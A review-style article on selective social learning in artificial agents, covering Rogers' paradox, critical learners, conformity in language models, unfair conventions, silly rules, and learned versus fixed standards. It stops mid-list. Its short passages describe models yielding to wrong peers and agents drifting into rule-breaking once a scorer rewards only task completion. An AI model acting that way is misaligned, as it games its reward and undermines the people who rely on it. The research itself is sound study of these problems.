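# Selective social learning and resistance to social influence in artificial agents

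## Why agents learn from others, and why copying everything fails

Social learning is learning from the behaviour, answers or reactions of others rather than from one's own trial and error. Biologists and psychologists have long studied it in animals and people, and computer scientists now study it in artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions or answers in pursuit of a goal. An agent that learns from others avoids a lot of trial and error, but it can also pick up their mistakes and bad habits. To avoid that, it needs a criterion for deciding what to learn, or from whom. Social learning that uses such a criterion is selective social learning. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, use the term more narrowly, for the problem of finding the best agent to learn from.

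*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes an early example of an agent that learns from its companions in a simulated three-dimensional world, called GoalCycle3D. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. After training, the agent could watch an expert navigate, then recall what the expert had shown it. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), it could learn a new behaviour from a single human demonstration, although its training had included no human data.

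A learner placed next to an expert does not necessarily learn from it. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), newcomers averaged 14.4 achievements per episode when they could see an expert and about as many when they could not. The expert averaged 15.8. An extra training objective intended to encourage social learning made no clear difference. The expert probably had little to teach, because newcomers could nearly match it unaided.

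Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from their peers through text. A peer is another agent whose answer or action the learner sees before making its own decision. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answers a question alone, then answers again after reading that several peers unanimously agree on a different answer. Wrong peers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and correct peers can do the reverse, so a model that never yields avoids new errors but also misses corrections.

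The agents in these examples learn different things from each other. In the simplest case, the learner copies an action, such as turning left where the demonstrator, the agent or person whose behaviour it can copy, turned left. A learner may instead infer the rule or goal behind the action, so that it can adapt when the left turn is blocked. One technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. A learner can also accept a peer's answer, in which case it may not see how the peer reached it.

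Copying can give learners the kind of knowledge that researchers often attribute to inference. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) reports simulations in which learners searched for rewards in a grid of four walled quadrants, first with an expert in view and then without it. The learners developed a flexible representation of the environment without trying to infer the expert's goals.

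Many of the rules an agent might infer concern how to behave among others. A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem that could have been solved in other ways, such as which side of the road to drive on. A norm is a shared rule about what members of a group may or must do, which they uphold through sanctions. Sanctions are reactions that reward or penalise behaviour, such as praise, rebukes or fines, and so signal the norm. With a convention, the majority is right because it is the majority, so a driver who decides independently which side of the road is better is dangerous. But a majority can be wrong about a matter of fact, and a group can consistently sanction people to uphold an unfair norm.

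### When to copy, and whom

Animals and people copy selectively. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) describes social learning strategies as evolved rules for when to use information from others and whom to learn from.

One such rule is to copy when uncertain. Rats choosing between two unfamiliar foods prefer the one they smell on a companion's breath, but the companion has much less influence when the rats already know the foods. Task difficulty has a similar effect. In experiments, captive monkeys learned from one another how to open hard puzzle boxes but showed no sign of social learning with easy ones.

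Copying the majority pools the experience of many individuals, which works well if they learned independently. If each newcomer defers to those who chose before it, an early error can spread through the whole group. Economists call this an information cascade. Every member may be acting sensibly on what it sees, but the tenth choice adds almost no evidence to the first few.

Copying successful agents is unreliable for a different reason, because it is hard to tell what made them successful, especially when luck is involved. Suppose one option usually earns slightly more than the others but occasionally loses very badly. It wins most comparisons, so a population whose members always switch to whatever just earned someone else more can end up with the option that has the lowest expected payoff. Agents can avoid this by switching with a probability proportional to the size of the advantage,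 because the rare large losses then count for more than the frequent small wins.

People also copy prestigious individuals, those whom others already defer to. This means the learner doesn't have to assess anyone's skill, but it also lets influence spread from one field to another, as when film stars sway their fans' politics.

### Checking the source and the content

All of these rules rely on cues that are easy to observe but only loosely tied to the quality of what the learner copies. People also look beyond these cues. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others.

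Some of these mechanisms assess the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both qualities depend on circumstances, so an expert on Japanese prints deserves less trust when she is selling one.

Vigilance towards content works mainly by checking whether a claim is coherent with what the listener already believes. Understanding the claim brings some background beliefs to mind, and comparing it with those few takes little extra effort. If they clash, the listener may dismiss a source it never thought reliable, or correct a belief it held only loosely. If it is confident in both the source and the belief, it must revise its view of one of them, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

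This account requires that a person can understand a claim without accepting it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had found evidence that seemed to contradict this. They showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by the signal "true" or "false", and distracted some participants while the signal appeared. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement at first and needed a further step to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what the words meant. In later experiments the false statements had consequences, for example that a certain man was not a good father, and participants no longer accepted them automatically. This reply answers the experiment fairly well, but it leaves open how people treat claims that seem unimportant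 when they hear them.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic tenets of the account. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training, which is a weakness in the account. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, answers that hearers' vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest. If so, a hearer need not catch many lies, because the risk of exposure deters most speakers from lying. This protection would be much weaker against a source with no reputation to lose, and an artificial agent may well meet such sources.

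### Following others as evidence, and following them to fit in

Vigilance guards against bad evidence, but people sometimes agree with a group for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two kinds of influence that earlier experiments had conflated. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can voice an opinion he disbelieves to please his friends, or believe an opponent he has no wish to please.

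Their experiment adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants match the length of a line after hearing other people unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. Each student faced 24 such wrong answers. Students sitting face to face with the experimenters' accomplices gave the same wrong answer 7.1 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons did so 5.9 times. The experimenters told another group of students, also behind partitions, that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students averaged 12.5 errors. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

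When students committed to their own judgement by writing it on a sheet of paper before learning what the others had chosen, the average fell to between 1.4 and 2.5 errors. The 5.9 errors behind the partitions do not measure informational influence alone, because many of those students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

The distinction also applies to artificial agents, even if they have no feelings. An agent whose training rewarded agreement has a reason to agree with others whether or not they are right. Better information about which peers are reliable would help an agent that follows others as evidence, but would do little for one that follows them for approval. Both kinds of influence may affect language models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models conform most on the tasks they find hardest, as expected under informational influence. *Collective Intelligence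 or Collective Error?* (2026) cites experiments in which rising social pressure could make an agent less accurate even among capable peers.

### Rogers' result

Copying has a limit even when every source is honest and nobody cares about fitting in. The anthropologist Alan Rogers demonstrated this with a thought experiment in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He imagined a species, the "snerdwump", living in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps learn alone, at some loss of fitness, and always find the behaviour that suits current conditions. Others copy a member of the previous generation. Rogers compares them to rats choosing what to eat. A rat that copies its elders will poison itself less often than one that samples everything.

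When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has learned alone, so they get current information with little effort and do better than lone learners. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy each other, and their information becomes outdated. If everyone copied, nobody would be monitoring the environment. Natural selection favours whichever type is doing better, so the population settles at the mix where both do equally well. Since a lone learner's payoff does not depend on what others do, the population's average payoff at that mix is the same as if nobody copied.

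Suppose correct behaviour is worth 10 points and incorrect behaviour is worth nothing. Learning alone always succeeds but uses up 4 points, so a lone learner nets 6. Copying uses up no points, so a copier averages 10 times the share of copied behaviour that is correct. The two do equally well when that share is 60%.

Rogers' mathematics shows how the population gets there. Let *p* be the proportion of copiers and *u* the chance that the environment changes in any generation. The behaviour that a copier picks up goes back to a lone learner *n* generations ago with probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*). It still works only if the environment has not changed since, which has probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Summing over every possible *n* gives the share of copied behaviour that is correct:

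(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

If the chance of change is one in ten, this share is 90% when copiers are very rare and falls to 60% when five in six individuals are copiers. At that point, everyone still nets 6, even though most individuals learn by copying.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates the argument, reproduces the result with lone learners who succeed only half the time. Copiers grow to about four-fifths of the population without raising its average fitness. They do raise it when the simulated environment stays constant, but few real environments do. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and found that, when individuals copy those nearby, copying can spread even while it lowers average fitness below what lone learners would achieve.

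Rogers concluded that if culture does raise average success, it must do so through some feature missing from his model.

### The critical social learner

In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a learner that copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. The imaginary animals in Rogers' model, by contrast, either always copy or never do.

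At the settling point of the population above, 60% of copied behaviour is correct and everyone averages a payoff of 6. If one critical learner joins with a perfect check that doesn't reduce its payoff, it keeps the 60% of copies that are good, earning 10 from each, and discards the other 40%, learning alone for a net 6. Its average payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces the average payoff by less than 2.4.

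The advantage grows as the strategy spreads, because critical learners leave correct behaviour for others to copy. If everyone is a critical learner, copying fails only when the environment has just changed, and the average payoff before subtracting the effort of checking rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A blind copier in this population would get 9 by relying on everyone else's checking, so blind copiers can free ride if checking lowers a critical learner's payoff by more than 0.6. If checking lowers it by 1.2, the population settles into a mix of blind copiers and critical learners in which 80% of copied behaviour is correct. Both types then average a net payoff of 8, which is still better than learning alone.

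According to Enquist and colleagues, once critical learning is established, no rival strategy can displace it unless copying is highly inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying costs much more than learning alone. Rendell and colleagues found further exceptions in which blind copying still wins. They also state that critical learning assumes an individual can tell that a behaviour does not suit the environment without knowing which behaviour would. That assumption is reasonable when a learner tries to crack a nut and fails. It is much less safe when the harm comes late or falls on somebody else, since the learner may then see nothing wrong with what it copied.

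In the same example, a critical learner gains from checking only if it rejects bad copies at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose it rejects a proportion *d* of bad copies and a proportion *f* of good ones. At the point where 60% of copies are correct, its net benefit is 6 + 2.4(*d* − *f*), assuming the check itself subtracts nothing. A learner that rejects 90% of bad copies and 10% of good ones nets about 7.9. One that rejects half of the good copies and half of the bad ones nets 6, the same as a learner that rejects everything or nothing.

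Language models have the same problem. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* finds that an instruction can make a model prefer its own answer, but the model then rejects correct peers along with wrong ones. Asking the model to reason through the question first gives it a derivation that is independent of its peers. On exam subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this was the only intervention that improved both their resistance to wrong peers and their openness to correct ones.

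## Deciding what must be judged before it is copied, and by what standard

Checking takes effort and can go wrong, so the designer of a selective learner must first decide what the agent may copy freely and what it must check. Two simple games show what this decision depends on.

In the first game, two drivers approach each other, and each keeps left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and score 1 point each. Otherwise they collide and score nothing. Either convention is stable, because a driver who switches alone will crash, and both conventions serve everyone equally well. A newcomer who copies the first car it sees is safe at once, while one who first tries both sides at random crashes in half of those encounters and ends up with the same convention.

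In the second game, two agents divide a windfall of 10 units. Each demands an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, and if they add up to more, both get nothing. Suppose one agent in each pair is senior and the other junior, and by custom the senior demands 9 and the junior 1. A junior agent that demands more gets nothing, and one that demands less gets less. The same is true of the senior agent, so the custom is stable. A custom of demanding 5 each is also stable.

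Success at coordination does not show which custom is unfair. Under both, the demands always fit together, every pair earns 10 in total, and no agent can do better by changing only its own demand. Enquist and colleagues' critical learner copies first and experiments only if the result disappoints. In the junior role, it would try demanding 5, get nothing, and go back to 1. Imagining an equal chance of being senior or junior does not help either, because the average payoff is 5 under both customs. To reject the 9/1 split, an agent needs a standard that depends on how payoffs are distributed, such as maximin, the principle of making the worst-off member as well off as possible.

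Based on these games, a designer could sort rules by asking how payoffs would change, for everyone affected, if the whole group moved to another stable rule. Switching from left to right changes nobody's payoff, so an agent may copy either without judging it first. A move from a 9/1 split to 5/5 transfers 4 units from one agent to the other, so an agent should judge such a rule before copying it. The designer has to count outsiders too, because two firms that settle on the same high price coordinate perfectly and share the gains equally, but at their customers' expense.

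A learner often lacks the information this test requires. It sees the rule in force but rarely the alternatives, and it may know only its own payoff. An agent that cannot tell which kind of rule it has met can still comply first and judge the rule later, provided that complying does no serious harm in the meantime.

### Following a rule without passing it on

An agent that finds a rule unfair must still decide what to do about it. If a junior agent demands 5 while its partner demands 9, neither gets anything, because the demands add up to 14 and only 10 units are available. The junior agent loses the 1 unit it would have received under the rule, and its partner loses 9. A senior agent that lowers its demand to 5 on its own does not help much either, because its partner still demands and gets only 1, and the other 4 units go to nobody. The senior agent would have to announce its demand beforehand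 so that the junior one could safely ask for more.

If a proportion *x* of senior agents demands 5, a junior agent that refuses to comply and demands 5 earns 5*x* on average, compared with a certain 1 for complying. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only once more than one in five senior agents demands 5. Junior agents can also give senior agents a reason to change. If a proportion *y* of junior agents demands 5, a senior agent that demands 9 earns 9(1 − *y*) on average. Once *y* exceeds four-ninths, it would do better to demand 5, which is compatible with every junior agent's demand. A single agent in a large population cannot raise either proportion enough by itself.

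An agent can follow a rule without passing it on, which is a middle option between full compliance and refusal. A junior agent would keep demanding 1, but it would not sanction others who demand 5 or teach the custom to newcomers. Its designers would also have to keep its behaviour out of the records that later agents copy, because a learner that copies actions treats a demand of 1 as a demonstration, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

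This response is appropriate when a rule mainly disadvantages the agent following it and one agent's refusal would change nothing. It is not enough when following the rule would harm someone else. An agent told to deceive a customer because everyone in the office does so should refuse, even if refusing leaves it worse off.

When an agent passes on a rule together with the reason for it, the learner can check whether the reason still holds. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments in which people taught one another in chains. The first participants learned only that an action was inadvisable, for example because certain berries were poisonous. By the fourth generation, participants inferred that the action was impermissible and that people who did it would be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the explanation and passed on only instructions such as "Don't eat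 the purple berries!", which learners tended to take as norms.

### From what is done to what ought to be done

An agent might seem able to learn the right standard as well, simply by watching others for long enough. An argument usually traced to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume says that it cannot:

1. A learner observes what others do and how they react to one another.
2. These observations can show which behaviour is common, what it earns, and what the group rewards or punishes.
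3. A group with a fair rule and a group with an unfair one can look alike in all these respects. Both may show near-universal compliance, smooth coordination and prompt sanctions against anyone who deviates.
4. A learner that moves from "this group does and enforces X" to "agents ought to do X" therefore relies on a further premise, such as "what a group enforces is usually right", which the observations do not supply.

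It follows that at least part of the standard must come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

A learner that sees praise and blame sees more than behaviour, because they express judgements about what people ought to do. This helps it tell a norm from a habit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9. An observer might dismiss all this as inefficient habit if the others didn't mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers. Their mockery is good evidence that the Awá have a norm about arrows, but it shows only what they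 approve of and leaves open whether the man deserves such treatment.

Another objection accepts the gap but tries to bridge it with the premise that practices that have lasted probably serve some purpose. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describe groups in Latin America who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most can explain the practice only as tradition, yet the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. The premise is a sensible rule of thumb for practices like cooking, where a bad method eventually harms the people who use it. It is much weaker for rules about who gets what. The 9/1 custom also lasts, but it would last however badly it served junior agents.

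People often assume, without noticing, that what is common is right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* attributes some of this to familiarity. People tend to like what they have met often and to find surprises unpleasant, so they are friendlier towards someone who behaves in the usual way. This would explain why common behaviour comes to feel right, but it doesn't justify the feeling. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a forum post of self-described rough notes, argues that popularity is a poor test of what is right, and that models trained on feedback from whole communities might come to suppress unpopular views.

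### Rules that seem pointless

Common practice proves little, but an agent that rejected every rule whose benefit it could not see would reject a great many, because every society has rules with no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these silly rules, while stressing that they can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. In their terms, a rule is important if one agent's compliance directly affects another's payoff, and silly if it does not. A dress code is silly in this sense, while the rule about which side of the road to drive on is important, even though the choice of side is arbitrary.

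*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a silly rule can be useful. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning in a small two-dimensional world with berries of 24 colours. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps and included 8 agents from a population of 12. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for each berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it could hardly tell which one had poisoned it.

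Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. Firing it cost the user 20 points and the target 35, nearly as much as nine berries bring in. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, firing the beam never paid.
- With the important rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
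- With the silly rule added, eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences as eating the poisonous one.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the important rule, because punishment followed much sooner than the poison's effects. They learned faster when the silly rule was added. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and total rewards in the fourth, fifth and sixth were significantly higher with both rules than with the important rule alone. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Later in training, agents with both rules ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

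Köster and colleagues explain that enforcing a rule is a general skill, while complying with one is specific to that rule. An agent that has learned to spot, chase and hit an offender can do so whichever berry the offender ate. The silly rule gave agents more offenders to practise punishing, and once punishment had become reliable, agents had a clear reason to avoid the poisonous berry too. To check this, the researchers placed trained agents one at a time in a room that was empty except for a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

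Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those with more punishment early on tended to have less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance. In the 2020 version of the study, Köster and colleagues also found that the benefit tended to be larger in more crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was irregular.

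The experiment shows that a rule with no direct benefit can help a group learn one that matters, and a filter that drops every such rule would lose this help. However, the gain in total reward appeared only in the middle of training. The researchers also supplied the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the result does not show that such rules would arise by themselves. It also does not show that human societies have silly rules because they help people learn important ones.

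More seriously, an agent using the filter would drop the ban on the poisonous berry along with the harmless ban, because critical learning is weak when harm comes late. Both bans forbid a berry that is worth 4 points when eaten, so an agent judging them from its own experience would see no difference between them.

Silly rules may also help by showing members whether their group still enforces its rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who could stay or leave. Staying was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were willing to punish offenders, which no member could know for certain. Every interaction under a silly rule gave members another low-risk chance to see whether others would punish. The researchers then made members much less sure how many punishers there were, while keeping the true figure at 60%. If taking part required little effort or sacrifice,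 groups with many silly rules kept more of their members. When the true figure fell to 40%, so that leaving was the right decision, those groups also broke up sooner.

But in groups whose members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only reduced members' payoffs, and groups with many such rules collapsed quickly. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, members go through ten interactions for each one that matters. Each interaction reduces a member's payoff by 0.02, so ten reduce it by 0.2, which is all that the potential victim can expect to gain from the important one when 60% of members are punishers.

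A better filter would reject a rule because of evidence that it does harm, rather than for lack of evidence that it helps. It would still have to examine silly rules, because a rule that does not change anyone else's payoff can still seriously harm the people who must follow it or those the group shuns for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent that cannot follow every rule should give up the silly ones first, so it needs some idea of which rules are silly.

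Their work also suggests a possible problem with following a rule without passing it on. If many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and did not help enforce its silly rules, people might get less information about whether the group still enforces the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how serious this would be, and also raise the opposite concern, that machines that do enforce silly rules could change what the rules mean.

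### Fixed and learned standards

The designers can write the standard themselves or let the agent learn it from a community. A fixed standard of equal shares would give the right result in the windfall game, but it would also rule out a 9/1 split in favour of a partner who did nine-tenths of the work, which many people would call fair. A community's behaviour may reflect distinctions like this that the designers did not think of.

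Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, taught agents a standard of generosity from the behaviour of 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. The participants played a cooking game in which two chefs made onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. One chef had the onions close by and could pass some to the other, which left less time for its own soups. In the first round, Latino participants in this position passed an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each group valued the other chef having an onion, and trained one agent on each estimate.

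The agents reproduced the difference between the groups, including in six new kitchen layouts, and carried it over to a task in which an agent could give money to a poorer one. This transfer depended on the researchers deciding by hand that onions in the first task corresponded to money in the second. They did not test whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way when giving money. The samples also differed in gender, which appeared to influence sharing too. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. The agents therefore learned the average habits of two samples in one game, which may not be the same as the values of two cultures.

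*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed and learned standards in a mathematical model. In each situation, an agent can complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. Humans reward one action or the other, and only copies of the agent that took the rewarded action are reproduced.

The simplest fixed standard gives each objective, such as completing a task or following a rule, a constant weight. If the task has any weight, an agent using this standard will break the rule when the task is valuable enough, even in situations where humans never reward breaking it.

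A learned standard in the same model works by counting. If a situation has come up *n* times and humans rewarded the task on *k* of those occasions, the agent completes the task with probability

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the probability at one half before the agent has any experience. As experience accumulates, the probability approaches the frequency with which humans reward the task, regardless of the task's value. In a simulation with 144 situations, the counting agent needed about 1,260 generations to overtake the best possible fixed weights. After 20,000 generations, its shortfall from the ideal was about one fifteenth that of the fixed weights.

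A designer can also fix a standard as an outright prohibition, which no reward can outweigh and no later experience can weaken, even if the prohibition is mistaken. If humans in fact reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a line of agents that always refuses dies out in the model after 20 encounters on average. This result depends on the harsh assumption that an unrewarded agent leaves no copies. When Brennan and colleagues relaxed that assumption, always refusing could be the best policy even if humans occasionally rewarded the action. They recommend prohibitions where the designer is sure that humans never reward an action, and learning otherwise.

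### The regress objection

The agent needs a standard because others may teach it bad behaviour, but if it learns the standard from those same others, they can teach it a bad standard too. A newcomer that learns what is fair from a population with the 9/1 custom will conclude that 9/1 is fair, and its filter will let through the rule it was meant to block. The agent could check the first standard against a second, but the same problem arises if it learns the second from others too.

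The two studies of learned standards show that the danger is real. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could teach an agent a community's prejudices as readily as its generosity. Their experiment also shows how easily the behavior that agents learn from can change. In the second round, some participants played with a computer-controlled chef that passed them onions. In the third, they shared significantly more than in the first, while participants who had received no help hardly changed. The researchers trained their agents only on the first round. If they had used the third, one minute of play with a program would have altered the standard the agents learned.

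In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that has met a situation 100 times, and has seen humans reward good conduct every time, breaks the rule with probability 1/102. Suppose its developers then train it in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. After 100 encounters there, it breaks the rule half the time, but its first violation is likely to come within about 12. If the agent had seen good conduct rewarded 1,000 times instead of 100, it would take ten times as long to reach that rate, but its first violation would be likely within 37 encounters, only about three times as long.

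One way to end the regress is to give the agent a small fixed core and let it learn the rest. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the agent learns from and what it does, to block discriminatory or unlawful behaviour. A commenter on the forum post proposes a core of values that nearly everyone shares, such as that human extinction would be very bad. The poster broadly agrees, but points out that somebody still has to choose and defend those particular values. A core that nearly everyone accepts may also be too thin to settle the disputed cases. For example, most people agree that fairness is good, but a population with the 9/1 custom could agree with that too.

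Another approach is to make the standard change slowly, so that a short period of bad influence cannot overturn it. Brennan and colleagues found support for this in small neural networks that learned to predict which action humans would reward. After about 139 good encounters with each situation and 21 bad ones, a network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time. Networks that trained only on the latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after fewer than four bad encounters. But a long memory also makes bad early learning slow to undo. In the model, an agent that starts in the bad environment needs about as many good encounters to recover as it had bad ones.

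The agent could also learn its standard from people other than those whose behaviour it judges. The forum post proposes that communities train their own models, while weaker feedback from humanity as a whole keeps each model within limits that other cultures can tolerate. An outside source could expose a local 9/1 custom if outsiders do not share it, but it would protect least against injustices common to most societies.

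Defenders of learned standards can also answer that the objection applies to fixed standards too. Designers learned their own values from a community, so a fixed standard contains whatever biases they absorbed, and no standard is free of all influence. This is correct, but a learned standard is more exposed. Others can examine a fixed standard before the agent is released, and the people the agent meets afterwards cannot change it. A learned standard can be changed by any of those people, including any who set out to corrupt it.

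## Learning a community's rules from behaviour and sanctions

An agent must learn a rule before it can judge it, and many of a community's rules are unwritten. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot starting work in a care home. It has no list of rules for where to walk without disturbing residents or when it may change the television channel, so it must infer them from what people do and how they react.

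Behaviour alone leaves several explanations open. If nobody in a café leaves by the left door, a rule may forbid it, but the door may also be locked or just further from the tables. Sanctions can show which explanation is right, as the mockery did with the Awá arrows, but they are often vague. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people tend to show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion, so a newcomer may see that somebody did something wrong without knowing what.

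### Predicting what the group will punish

One method learns only to predict sanctions and ignores the wording of the rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested it on 16 agents in a simulated berry field. The berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best by planting only one. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others.

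Agents can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target, and a second hit soon afterwards subtracts 10 points. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and eating can turn it grey, so the others can see who is not doing their share. Each agent learns as follows:

1. Whenever any agent is in range to zap another, the learner receives a record of what that agent saw and whether it fired.
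2. A neural network, the classifier, looks at the scene and estimates the probability *q* that the agent will fire.
3. The network adjusts itself to reduce its error, which is −ln *q* if the agent fires and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. After a 90% prediction, the error is 0.11 if the zap comes and 2.30 if it doesn't.
4. The learner gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier's estimate is at least 50%, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it is lower.

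The fourth step gets agents to join in the group's punishments, which makes those punishments more consistent and easier to learn from. Over 20 runs, the most common colour took up more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more in total than similar agents without a classifier.

In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents that saw every sanction. The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after a set period, because otherwise the group's reward rose early and then fell. They could not establish why. One possibility is that once nobody breaks the rule, there are no more punishments to learn from, and the classifier forgets the rule. Stopping the learning avoids this, but the classifier then cannot adapt if the community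 changes its rules.

### Inferring the rule itself

In another method, the learner tests explicit candidate rules against what it sees. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) wrote out 68 candidates for a small simulated world with apple trees, a river and private plots. They included prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's land, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

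The learner assumes that everyone follows the same rules and otherwise pursues their own interests. For each candidate rule, it works out how useful each action would be to an agent that obeyed the rule, and assumes the agent is more likely to choose more useful actions. After observing what an agent does, it updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, multiplying its old belief in each candidate by the probability of the observation if that candidate holds, then rescaling the results. For example, if an agent walks around its neighbour's apples when it could easily have taken them, the learner becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking them.

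These learners saw no sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions would give an agent evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to comply, and the same calculation can include them. Suppose a newcomer to a café thinks two rules equally likely. Under rule A, nobody may leave by the left door. Under rule B, only customers in green shirts may not. The newcomer then sees a man in an orange shirt leave by the left door, and another customer rebukes him. If rule A holds, the chance of a rebuke is, say, 90%, because people let some offences pass. If rule B holds, it is 5%, because people occasionally make mistakes. The newcomer's belief in rule A rises from 0.5 to

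(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The absence of a sanction is also evidence. If nobody had rebuked the man, the two probabilities would have been 10% and 95%, and belief in rule A would have fallen to about 0.10. A rebuke to someone in a green shirt would not have helped the newcomer tell which rule holds, because both rules forbid what that person did.

In the apple world, the learner watched three experienced agents that practised five norms. It acquired most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end it had adopted, on average, 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were in force. Some of the false rules came from coincidence. For example, cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so agents never moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that a rule forbade doing so.

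The learner also doubted a real rule. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed, so the learner's belief in this duty averaged only 0.4. Sanctions could correct this mistake, since others might rebuke a farmer who did not pay. Sanctions would do little to correct the learner's belief in the imaginary rule on moving, because nobody was ever in a position to break it.

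### How well language models infer a norm

A language model can put a rule into its own words, so it does not need a list of candidates. Li and colleagues tested how well models do this with 50 arbitrary norms, which they invented so that models could not simply recall norms from their training. The norms fall into four families:

- Access (12 norms) limits where an agent may go. For example, nobody may leave by the bottom door.
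- Procedure (11 norms) limits how or when an agent may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) sets the shape of the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation (11 norms) governs shared resources. One norm allows at most two agents in a marked zone at a time.

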